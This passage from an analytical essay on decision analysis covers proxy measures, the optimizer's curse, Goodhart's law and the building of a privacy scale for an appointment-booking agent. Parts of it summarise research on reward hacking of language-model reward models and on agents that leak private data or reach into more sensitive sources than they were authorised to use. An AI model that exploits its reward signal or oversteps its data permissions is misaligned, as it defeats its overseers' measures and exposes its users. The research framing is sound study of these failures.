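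Analysts still ask people to weight measures directly. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a way to weight the metrics used to evaluate AI systems. Stakeholders respond to hypothetical sets of results, from which a statistical model estimates a utility for each level of each metric. The framework then adds up the utilities of a metric's levels to score the whole metric. That sum depends on where the analyst puts the zero. Level utilities of 0, 1 and 2 add up to 3, while utilities of −1, 0 and 1 add up to 0, although they express the same preferences. A weight should instead reflect the difference between the best and worst levels, which is 2 in both cases. Even with that correction, stakeholders who value a metric for the sake of something else must still work out in their heads what the metric implies about that other thing.

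### Building a link model

The analyst can start with an influence diagram, putting the fundamental attribute at the end and asking what affects it besides the proxy. Keeney describes impact models for air pollution that do this by combining the sources and amounts of pollution with weather patterns to predict concentrations. Some also predict effects on health. In the smelter case, illness depends on emissions, but also on whether the valley traps the smoke, how many people live downwind, how old they are, and how much traffic there is. The decision analyst Shachter notes that the structure of such a diagram also shows which factors are irrelevant. If the price of metal affects illness only through the smelter's emissions, the analyst can leave it out of the link model.

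The next step is to assign probabilities, which need not come from the people who draw the arrows. A councillor may know that weather matters and leave it to a meteorologist to say how much. If records exist for comparable places, the analyst can estimate the probabilities from them. If not, he asks experts, preferably several, and records the reasons for their answers.

Suppose the largest unknown is whether cold air traps the smoke in the valley each winter. Nobody has measured this at the site, and the experts consider it as likely as not. They estimate the expected utility of illness in each case:

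| | Smoke disperses | Valley traps the smoke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest emissions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Highest emissions | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The figures used above are averages, but the analyst can test how much the decision depends on whether the valley traps the smoke. If the smoke were certain to disperse, the difference between the lowest and the highest emissions would be 0.3, and the rescaled weight on emissions would be 31 per cent. If the valley were certain to trap it, the difference would be 0.5 and the weight 43 per cent. The benefit of the tight controls therefore lies between 45 and 75 million dollars. Since they cost an extra 70 million, they are the better choice only if the probability that the valley traps the smoke is above five in six.

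The council can use the same figures to work out how much to spend on finding out whether the valley traps the smoke. If it knew that the valley trapped the smoke, it would choose the tight controls and be 5 million dollars better off than with the loose ones. If it knew that the smoke dispersed, it would keep the loose controls, which it would have chosen anyway. The two cases are equally likely, so a study that settled the question for certain would be worth at most 2.5 million dollars. A study that was right 80 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because even a finding that the valley trapped the smoke would raise the probability only to 80 per cent, which is below the five in six needed for the council to choose the tight controls.

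Some decision makers do not want to state probabilities. *Reasoning maps for decision aid* (Montibeller and colleagues, 2008) offers them a qualitative link model. The decision maker first draws a network of means and ends, then uses their own verbal scale to rate the performance of the options and the strength of each link. This takes less effort and makes the reasoning visible. But words such as "strong" and "moderate" only rank the links. They don't determine whether emissions deserve 31 or 43 per cent of the weight, a difference that can change the choice in the smelter case.

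### When the link depends on the option

Two plans could each halve the smelter's yearly emissions, one by fitting filters that work all year and the other by closing the smelter from April to September. If the valley traps smoke in winter, the second plan leaves emissions unchanged in the months when they do the most harm. It would therefore leave more people ill than the first, even though both plans have the same proxy level.

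The analyst then has to make the expectation conditional on the option as well as on the proxy level:

v(y, a) = E[u(x) | y, a].

Suppose this is 0.55 for the filters and 0.40 for the summer closure. An analyst who used 0.55 for both would overrate the closure by 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 22.5 million dollars at the council's exchange rate between illness and money.

To find out whether he needs the extra condition, he can ask the epidemiologists whether, once they knew the yearly emissions, learning which plan had produced them would change their forecast of illness. If not, he can use one link model for all the options. He can make the same check in the diagram by looking for a route from the option to the objective that bypasses the proxy. Here there is one, through the season in which the smelter operates. Medical researchers use statistics to test a similar condition, whether a drug's effect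 on a laboratory measure accounts for its effect on patients.

Complaints are especially prone to this problem because, like reputation, they result largely from defects. Six months of testing might cut complaints from 40 per thousand units to 20 by removing defects, and customers would think better of the product. The manager could also get to 20 by taking the telephone number off the box, but the defects would remain, and customers who could not reach anyone might think worse of the company than before. Past records of complaints and reputation would not show this difference if no company in them had removed its number.

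Keeney describes a Woodward-Clyde Consultants study of sites for nuclear power plants. One objective was to minimise harm to salmonids, the family of fish that includes salmon and trout. Two sites could have the same result on the obvious measure, the number of fish killed, and still differ greatly on the objective. Losing all 1,000 fish in a stream is worse than losing 1,000 from a stream of 50,000, partly because the fish in each stream have a slightly different genealogy. For streams with fewer than 100,000 fish, the consultants built a utility function over two attributes, the percentage of the stream's fish killed and the number of fish in the stream. For larger streams they used only the number killed, because a plant was very unlikely to kill even half of so many fish. Adding a second attribute is often simpler than making a separate link for every option, provided that somebody can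 identify the missing factor and measure it.

Picking the option with the best proxy score out of many can also weaken the link between the proxy and the objective, even when that option has no special effect on the link.

### Predicting objectives from given attributes

Many people face decisions described by attributes that somebody else has chosen. A laptop buyer, for example, sees processor speed, battery capacity and weight in grams, but her objectives are to work on trains and avoid back pain. She can assign weights to the specifications directly, or first state how they contribute to each objective and then assign weights to the objectives.

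Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006), in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, compared these two approaches by simulation. In the direct approach, the decision maker estimates the attribute weights herself. In the two-step approach, she starts from the given attributes and identifies her objectives, then assesses models that predict performance on each objective from the attributes, and a preference model over the objectives. The two-step approach produced less error in the expressed preferences, except when there were only a few attributes and objectives.

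A simple calculation suggests one reason for this pattern. Suppose that every judgement has a typical random error of 30 per cent and that the errors are independent. A weight judged directly then has an error of 30 per cent. In the two-step approach, an attribute's weight for one objective is the product of two judgements, how much the objective matters and how much the attribute contributes to it. The product has an error of about 43 per cent, so with a single objective the two-step approach is less accurate. But if the attribute serves three objectives equally, its weight is the sum of three such products, whose errors partly cancel, leaving an error of about 25 per cent. With two objectives, the approaches are about equally accurate.

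A simulation shows only what follows from the errors it assumes, which may not be the errors people make. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, had earlier used simulation to compare ways of eliciting weights, assuming that people's judgements were unbiased and erred only at random. If people consistently give proxies too much weight, as in the pollution experiment, asking about objectives first has an advantage that such a simulation leaves out. But this advantage disappears if the buyer's predictions are also biased, for instance because she believes that a faster processor will make her work faster.

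### The cost of a link model

An analyst who uses a link model still has to build a scale, because the formula for v(y) requires u(x), and u(x) requires some measure of x. Illness can be measured by counting cases, but reputation has no such measure, so the analyst must describe levels of reputation in words before linking complaints to them. Once the scale exists, the analyst can ask experts to forecast the level of reputation under each option directly, or ask them to forecast complaints and use the link model to infer reputation from those forecasts.

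Direct forecasts rely on the same knowledge. An epidemiologist who says that the tight controls give a 60 per cent chance of few cases has thought about emissions, weather and people, but has not written down the steps. The link model adds a record that others can check, but requires more questions. It is most useful when there are many options and the same link applies to all of them. For 20 control plans, direct forecasting requires 20 judgements about illness. If the smelter's engineers already have emissions forecasts for all 20, a link model with five emissions levels requires only five judgements.

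Forecasting the objective directly is better when the link between the proxy and the objective would differ from option to option. Keeney reprints a scale that Kalelkar and colleagues built to compare the safety of moving hazardous materials by rail, road, water and pipeline. Its levels run from no effect, through a harmless residue such as sugar or grain, to leaf damage, the death of most smaller animals and finally the sterilisation of the whole environment. Tonnes spilled would have been easy to count, but the analysts would have needed a separate link between tonnes and damage for each material, because a tonne of poison does far more damage than a tonne of grain. The described levels let them put odours, damaged leaves and dead animals on one scale.

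Organisations may already have most of a link model. Keeney observes that analysts can spend several person-years predicting the consequences of each option, and the decision maker then thinks about the results for perhaps a week. He suggests that, for some problems, it would be worthwhile to move a few person-months from predicting consequences to modelling preferences. Where the existing model stops at emissions or concentrations, some of that time could go into extending it to illness, so that the council can value an outcome it cares about.

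The manager has only two options, and nobody has yet forecast complaints for either, so she should ask people who know her customers and retailers to forecast the described levels of reputation directly. A link model would be worthwhile if the company launched a dozen products a year and tracked complaints and customers' opinions after each, because the company could then estimate the link from its own records and use it for the next launch.

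## Mathematical results on maximising a proxy

Suppose the manager has 100 product designs to choose from instead of two launch dates. A panel of test customers scores each design, and she uses the score as a proxy for the reputation the design would earn. The designs' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. If she picks the design with the highest score, its score will be about 3.5 on average, but its true value will be only about 1.8. The best of the 100 designs has a true value of about 2.5 on average.

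### Selection and the optimizer's curse

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.41, which puts the highest score at 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55 on average. Value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any score is true value. In general, if the score U is the sum of a value V and an independent error X, both normal with mean 0, then

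E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Choosing by the panel's score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0. The winner's true value also keeps rising as the number of designs grows. With 10,000 designs, the highest score would be about 5.4 and the winner's true value about 2.7. But the score is a poor guide among the highest-scoring designs. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 across all designs but only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent, so the manager should compare her finalists on some other measure.

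The winning score overestimates the design's true value by about 1.8 on average, even though the panel's scores are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens whenever someone picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

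The proof takes two steps, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

score(c) − value(c) ≥ score(c) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b).

The left inequality holds because b has the highest value, and the right one because c has the highest score. Because the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

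The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and her average disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally published 0.22 for this case, but replaced it in a *Correction* (2007) after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation. Errors that all the options share also do less harm. If the same lenient customers score every design, their leniency raises all the scores together and gives no design an advantage.

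Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates as noisy evidence. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. In the example of 100 designs, this means halving every score. The order stays the same, but the manager no longer expects the top-ranked design to have a true value of 3.5.

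The correction can change her choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose design A scores 3 with a small panel whose error has a standard deviation of 2, and design B scores 1.5 with a large panel whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives A an expected value of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and B an expected value of 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2.

An analyst who ranks options by v(y), the utility derived from a link model, has already made this correction, provided that the model's probabilities fit the options. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get these probabilities, and for a new kind of product there may be no records to estimate them from. Even when data exist, no single correction is best in every case. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several methods for estimating the value of the winning treatment in a randomised experiment. Using the winner's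 uncorrected average worked best when the treatments differed greatly, and a method that splits the data worked best when they were similar.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but some other kinds of error are usually small and occasionally enormous. For example, a score based on online reviews might be slightly wrong for most companies and wildly wrong for one that has bought ten thousand reviews. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential function as that value increases.

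Suppose that the designs' true values are still standard normal, but the error is now at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². Half of these errors lie between 1.15 and 2, a narrower range than the middle half of the normal errors. The average true value of the designs with the highest scores is nevertheless very different:

| Designs selected by score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
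|---|---|---|
| Top 8 per cent | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| Top 1 per cent | 1.9 | 0.21 |
| Top 0.01 per cent | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, stricter selection makes the result worse. A true value anywhere near 100 is practically impossible, so a score above 100 is almost always due to a huge error, and the winning design is then close to a random one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem assumes that value and error are independent, that the average value is finite, and that the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the value's. Under these assumptions, as the threshold for the score rises, the average value of the options above it approaches the average value of all options.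 If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value above the threshold grows without bound.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a learned function that scores the system's outputs in place of human judges. To keep the system from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers add a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty need not help when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose training raises the system's average reward by 10 points. The system could achieve this by producing an output overrated by 1,000 points once in 100 replies, or one overrated by a million points once in 100,000 replies. The second option hardly changes its behaviour, so the penalty is tiny, and nearly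 all its replies are no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors had light tails. However, they could not search all possible texts, so they may have missed one with an extreme score.

Light-tailed errors do not ensure that selecting for high scores finds high-value options if the size of the error depends on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of value. Options with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre options with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the selected options tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa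 and colleagues state, because an option with a value of 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score than one with a value of 0. Their point still stands, since even the strictest selection cannot raise the average much above 1, although far better options exist.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For high thresholds m, the average value of the options above the threshold is approximately

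m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error (a > b), which makes this expression positive. The correlation between score and value still goes to zero among the selected options, but value keeps rising, and they call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. Without their assumption, the result can be harmful. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers the expected value by a quarter of a point. This might happen when companies with worse products hide more complaints. Such a proxy correlates negatively with the objective from the start, so an analyst with a decent sample would notice the problem.

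In the second case, value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where value is lowest. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected options falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. For one version of the error, options that score above 100 have an average value of about 0.0001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it a strong Goodhart's law when maximising the measure harms the goal, and a weak one when it is merely useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that value falls faster in their example when the error's tail is lighter. This is only one example, but it shows that the tail alone does not determine how much harm selection does.

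### Four ways a proxy fails

Chance error is only one reason a high score can mislead. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The examples here concern trust and reputation.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal by some error, and high scores tend to have high errors | The design with the best score had an unusually friendly panel |
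| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme levels of the proxy | Good reviews usually go with trust, but customers suspect a shop that has only five-star reviews |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal | Customers return to companies they trust, but a two-year contract makes them return without trusting anyone |
| Adversarial | Other people manipulate the proxy for their own ends | A retailer stocks only highly rated brands, so suppliers buy ratings |

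The first type is the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and recommends Bayes' rule as the remedy. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they occur outside past experience. A company whose share of good reviews has ranged from 70 to 90 per cent cannot learn from its records what customers would think of 100 per cent.

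Causal failures require a link model that depends on the option, such as when the manager reduces complaints by removing the phone number from the box. Adversarial failures can begin after the analyst has finished, because suppliers have no reason to buy ratings until a retailer uses them. Once they start buying them, a link estimated from earlier data would be wrong even if it was accurate when it was estimated.

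### Omitted attributes

An error-free measure can still cause harm if it covers only part of what someone wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that can change them. The person gives the robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise them all indefinitely.

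Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and her utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so she tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

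| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked the system only up to the halfway point would conclude that the proxy worked well.

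Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles at some final state, every attribute its objective omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score. How bad this is for the person depends on how low the minimum is. Suppose, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible with the available resources or undesirable to the person. Then any fixed objective that leaves out an attribute eventually makes her arbitrarily badly off, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit of it always requires at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the extra utility from devoting more resources to it declines towards zero.

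The result does not hold if each extra unit of revenue is worth as much as the last. Suppose the sum of the four attributes is limited and the designer values a unit of revenue twice as much as a unit of any other attribute. She would then want all the resources to go to revenue, so leaving the other three attributes out of the proxy would do her no harm.

Several remedies work in the model, if utility and the resource limit are suitably smooth and curved:

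- The robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. Any gain on the proxy is then a gain in utility.
- The person updates the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources. This works if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for her to react.
- The person combines these methods. She names the most and the least rewarding attributes each time, and the robot leaves the others alone. The process then converges to the best possible state.

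In the example, the designer would start with revenue and engagement and stop the system when all four attributes reached 5. She would therefore need to know the level of well-being, which she left out of the objective because it was hard to measure. A constructed scale could help, with moderators rating well-being against described levels once a month. Monthly ratings would be far too slow for the system to optimise directly but might be frequent enough for her to decide when to change its objective. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system wastes resources without restriction, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

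The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a similar problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, where a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. For example, a bonus for closing complaints quickly would lead a customer-service worker to spend less time solving customers' problems properly. The model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

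The comparison with the robot is imperfect. An employee on a fixed wage may still do each task reasonably well out of interest or pride, so an employer can weaken the incentive and get a balanced result. The robot has no such motives. A weaker incentive would only make it move towards the same final state more slowly, so the designer has to stop it, restrict it or change its objective.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

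*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same expected reward when one has a higher expected true reward.

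One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the first proxy fails if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it compares cleaning the attic for certain with a 90 per cent chance of cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The expected proxy rewards are 1 and 0.9, so it chooses the attic, even though the expected true rewards are 1 and 1.8.

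Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Otherwise, if the two rewards rank any policies differently, even if one only ties two policies that the other separates, a small change to the policies can make the rankings opposite. The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones, because small changes remain possible in every direction.

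If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without being useless. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point they are tied, and the changed reward is an unhackable proxy. But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists. An analyst who already has a proxy, such as complaints, must still check whether it reverses the ranking of any two policies.

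The results are incomplete for infinite sets that do not allow small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues give one such set in which a simplified reward is unhackable and another in which it is not, but no general rule for telling the two kinds apart. The question is therefore open for many practical restrictions, such as when a company lets an agent vary its prices continuously but keeps the rest of its behaviour fixed.

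Their definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. One reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny or no agent would ever find the policy. They give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. The existence of that policy makes the proxy hackable, even though the owner would have little reason to object to a robot that only washes dishes.

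*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is what an agent already does, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The 2024 definition is closer to what a manager would want to know, which is whether using the proxy leaves her worse off than before. It would not count a case as reward hacking if the proxy stops improving the objective but does no harm.

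### How often real proxies fail

Nobody can calculate from these theorems what share of real proxies fail. Each result depends on facts that the analyst may not have. To apply the results on heavy tails, she has to know how often extreme errors occur, and a modest sample may contain none. In the example of the designs, the heavy-tailed error exceeds 10 in one case in 100, so about 60 per cent of samples of 50 would contain no error that large. She also needs the true values to calculate any errors, and for reputation, getting those values requires a scale that measures reputation directly.

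The results on omitted attributes depend on how far those attributes can fall and how long the agent keeps optimising the proxy. A company that stops halfway, because its staff get tired or its budget runs out, may see only benefits. Unhackability guarantees safety, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The researchers built those proxies themselves, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often proxies used by companies or governments fail.

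## Building a scale step by step for privacy

Suppose a patient lets a software agent book her medical appointments. The agent can read her e-mail, calendar and health records, and it has to decide how much to tell each clinic about her health. She has had treatment for depression, has told nobody at work, and now needs a knee specialist. An analyst who wants to compare disclosure rules for the agent needs a measure of her privacy. The figures in this example are invented.

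The procedure below draws partly on *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992), which proposes four steps for valuing things that have no market price: structure the problem, assess utilities, calculate the total, and test how sensitive it is. For a constructed attribute, the analyst also has to write the levels, test them on raters and look for options that exploit them.

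### Splitting privacy into parts

The analyst starts by asking the patient why privacy matters to her in this decision, and asks "why?" again about each answer. She does not want her manager to know about her depression, partly because he might pass her over for promotion and partly because she wants to choose whom she tells. She would mind him knowing even if he never acted on it, so choosing whom she tells is a fundamental objective. She also fears a higher insurance premium. If the analyst counts the premium under costs, he has to leave it out of the privacy scale.

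Her first list will probably be too short. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 94 students what mattered to them in choosing a poster, showed them a list of 36 candidate objectives, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly and 36 per cent said they had not thought hard enough. In three later experiments, people wrote longer lists, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing.

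So the analyst names some categories (work, family, money, the clinic itself), tells her that something important is probably missing, and asks for five more reasons. She adds that her parents would worry, and that a surgeon who reads about her depression might take her knee pain less seriously. The analyst would not have guessed her concern about the surgeon, and it means the scale has to cover what the clinic learns as well as what outsiders learn.

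Her answers show that the recipient matters as much as the information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity likewise defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data that a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

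### Looking for a natural attribute and drawing the diagram

According to Conservation Gateway, a website for conservation practitioners, two people who measure the same thing on a natural scale should get the same number. Stream flow passes this test, but resilience does not. For privacy, the nearest candidate is the number of people who learn about the depression. It passes, but it counts her manager the same as a pharmacist, so it is not comprehensive in Keeney and Gregory's sense. A questionnaire about how much she worries about privacy would not help either, because her answers would be the same whatever the agent did.

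The analyst therefore builds a scale. He first draws the influence diagram, with arrows running from the disclosure rule to the information the agent sends, then to what each recipient knows, and then to what the recipient might do.

Tests of real agents show which arrows are easy to forget. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, describe three ways agents violate privacy. An agent may send the protected fact, or more detail than the task needs. It may put the fact where too many people can see it, such as in a calendar description. Or it may leave the fact out but supply enough context for the recipient to deduce it. *AgentTell* (2026) adds that an agent can reveal something about the user without sending a message, through the option it clicks on a website. *GapLeak* (2026) considers forms that require information missing from the agent's authorised sources. The agent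 may then look in a more sensitive source that it can reach, rather than leave the field empty.

The analyst must also decide whether to measure what other people know or a later point on the diagram, what they do with that knowledge. He chooses what they know because testers can check what a recipient received, whereas nobody may ever find out why she missed a promotion. The drawback is that when she values "my manager knows", she has to guess what the manager would do. This is a milder form of the problem with proxies, since she also cares about his knowing for its own sake.

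### Fixing the range and writing the levels

The analyst sets the ends of the scale by looking at the real options. Gregory and colleagues say that the range should include every reasonably possible outcome and then stay fixed throughout the analysis. The best outcome here is that the clinic learns only what it needs, and the worst is that her manager finds out about the depression. A theft of all her records from the hospital that already holds them would be worse, but it is equally likely whatever the agent tells the knee clinic, so the analyst leaves it out.

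Four to six levels are usually enough, because very different outcomes share a level when there are fewer, and raters struggle to tell neighbouring levels apart when there are more. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* presents a case study of an invasive crayfish in Sweden, in which each of four attributes had four levels with detailed descriptions. The expert who gave the value judgements helped make the levels realistic, and the software showed him short texts instead of numbers. However, the analysts then used the level numbers 1 to 4 as utilities, which assumes that every step is worth the same.

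The patient's scale has five levels. A "sensitive detail" is anything on a list she drew up herself, including her depression, her medicine for it and her past therapy. If more than one level applies, the highest counts.

| Level | What happens over a year of bookings |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody learns or can correctly guess a sensitive detail, except clinic staff who need it for the visit |
| 1 | Clinic staff who do not need a sensitive detail learn it or can correctly guess it, but nobody outside the clinic does |
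| 2 | A stranger or a company outside the clinic learns or can correctly guess a sensitive detail, but has no say over her job, insurance or credit |
| 3 | Someone she knows, such as a colleague or a relative, learns or can correctly guess a sensitive detail, but has no such say |
| 4 | Someone with a say over her job, insurance or credit learns or can correctly guess a sensitive detail |

*Minim* (2026), a system that filters what an agent can see on a screen, instead scores each element of the screen from 0 to 10 on how sensitive it is and on how necessary it is to the task. Such scores suit a program that has to sort thousands of elements, but the patient cannot tell from a score of 7 who would learn what.

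### Testing whether raters agree

The analyst sets aside 40 test bookings that nobody used in writing the levels. Two people who did not write the scale independently read what the agent did in each booking and assign a level. With the first draft of the levels, which used only "learns" instead of "learns or can correctly guess", the raters agree on 28 of the 40 bookings, or 70 per cent.

Some of that agreement is luck. Given how often each rater used each level, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 20 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

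κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.63.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To find out what to fix, the analyst reads the 12 disputed cases. Eight involve entries such as "psychiatrist, 3 pm" in a calendar that her colleagues can see. One rater chose level 0 because nobody had told the colleagues anything, and the other chose level 3 or 4 because the colleagues could work it out from the entry. Weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the number of levels between the raters, is only 0.53 because these disagreements are wide.

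The patient says that a correct guess is as bad as being told, so the analyst adds the words "or can correctly guess". He needs 40 new cases because the raters have discussed the old ones. The raters agree on 36 of the new cases, and kappa rises to 0.87. In the other four, they choose neighbouring levels.

High agreement shows that the text is clear, but the text may still not describe what she cares about. For example, two raters would agree perfectly on the number of words in each message, even if length didn't matter to her. She should therefore place some of the cases herself and confirm that she would rather have a stranger know than have her sister know.

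In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use agreement differently, to decide which facts an agent should protect in their test tasks. They asked a language model for three judgements in each of three roles: someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept a fact only if all three roles agreed that disclosing it was wrong. This keeps disputable facts out of the benchmark, but those are the cases that would show whether a rule is clear. Nine answers from one model are also weaker evidence than answers from nine people, because the model may make the same mistake in every role.

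### Valuing the levels and ranking three policies

Using lotteries, the analyst finds that the patient's utilities for levels 0 to 4 are 1, 0.90, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The largest drop, from 0.75 to 0.25, is between a stranger knowing and an acquaintance knowing. The decision also depends on the wait for an appointment, which has a natural attribute, days. The wait ranges from 0 to 20 days, and its utility falls linearly from 1 to 0 over that range.

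He can set the weights with two questions from *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975), a study of the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde's objectives. He uses one to find two outcomes that the patient considers equally good. She says that level 4 with no wait is as good as level 3 with a wait of 20 days. The whole range of waiting is therefore worth as much to her as going from level 4 to level 3. That step is a quarter of the privacy range, so waiting gets a quarter of privacy's weight.

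The other question fixes the size of the weights. She is indifferent between getting level 0 with a 20-day wait for certain and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome on both attributes and a 20 per cent chance of the worst on both. This makes the weight on privacy 0.8 and the weight on waiting 0.2, which add up to 1, so the additive form fits her answers. At Woodward-Clyde, the constants for ten attributes added up to 4.505, so Keeney had to use the multiplicative form.

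The analyst compares three policies. Under "send everything", the agent attaches the user's full health record to each request and copies the details into her calendar. Under "fill in the form", it completes every field a clinic asks for, including the optional ones. Under "send the minimum", it leaves optional fields blank and asks her before adding anything, which slows the booking because clinics call back. People who have tested the agent supply the forecasts.

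| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average wait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 4 days | 0.730 |
| Fill in the form | 40% | 40% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 5 days | 0.856 |
| Send the minimum | 85% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 10 days | 0.878 |

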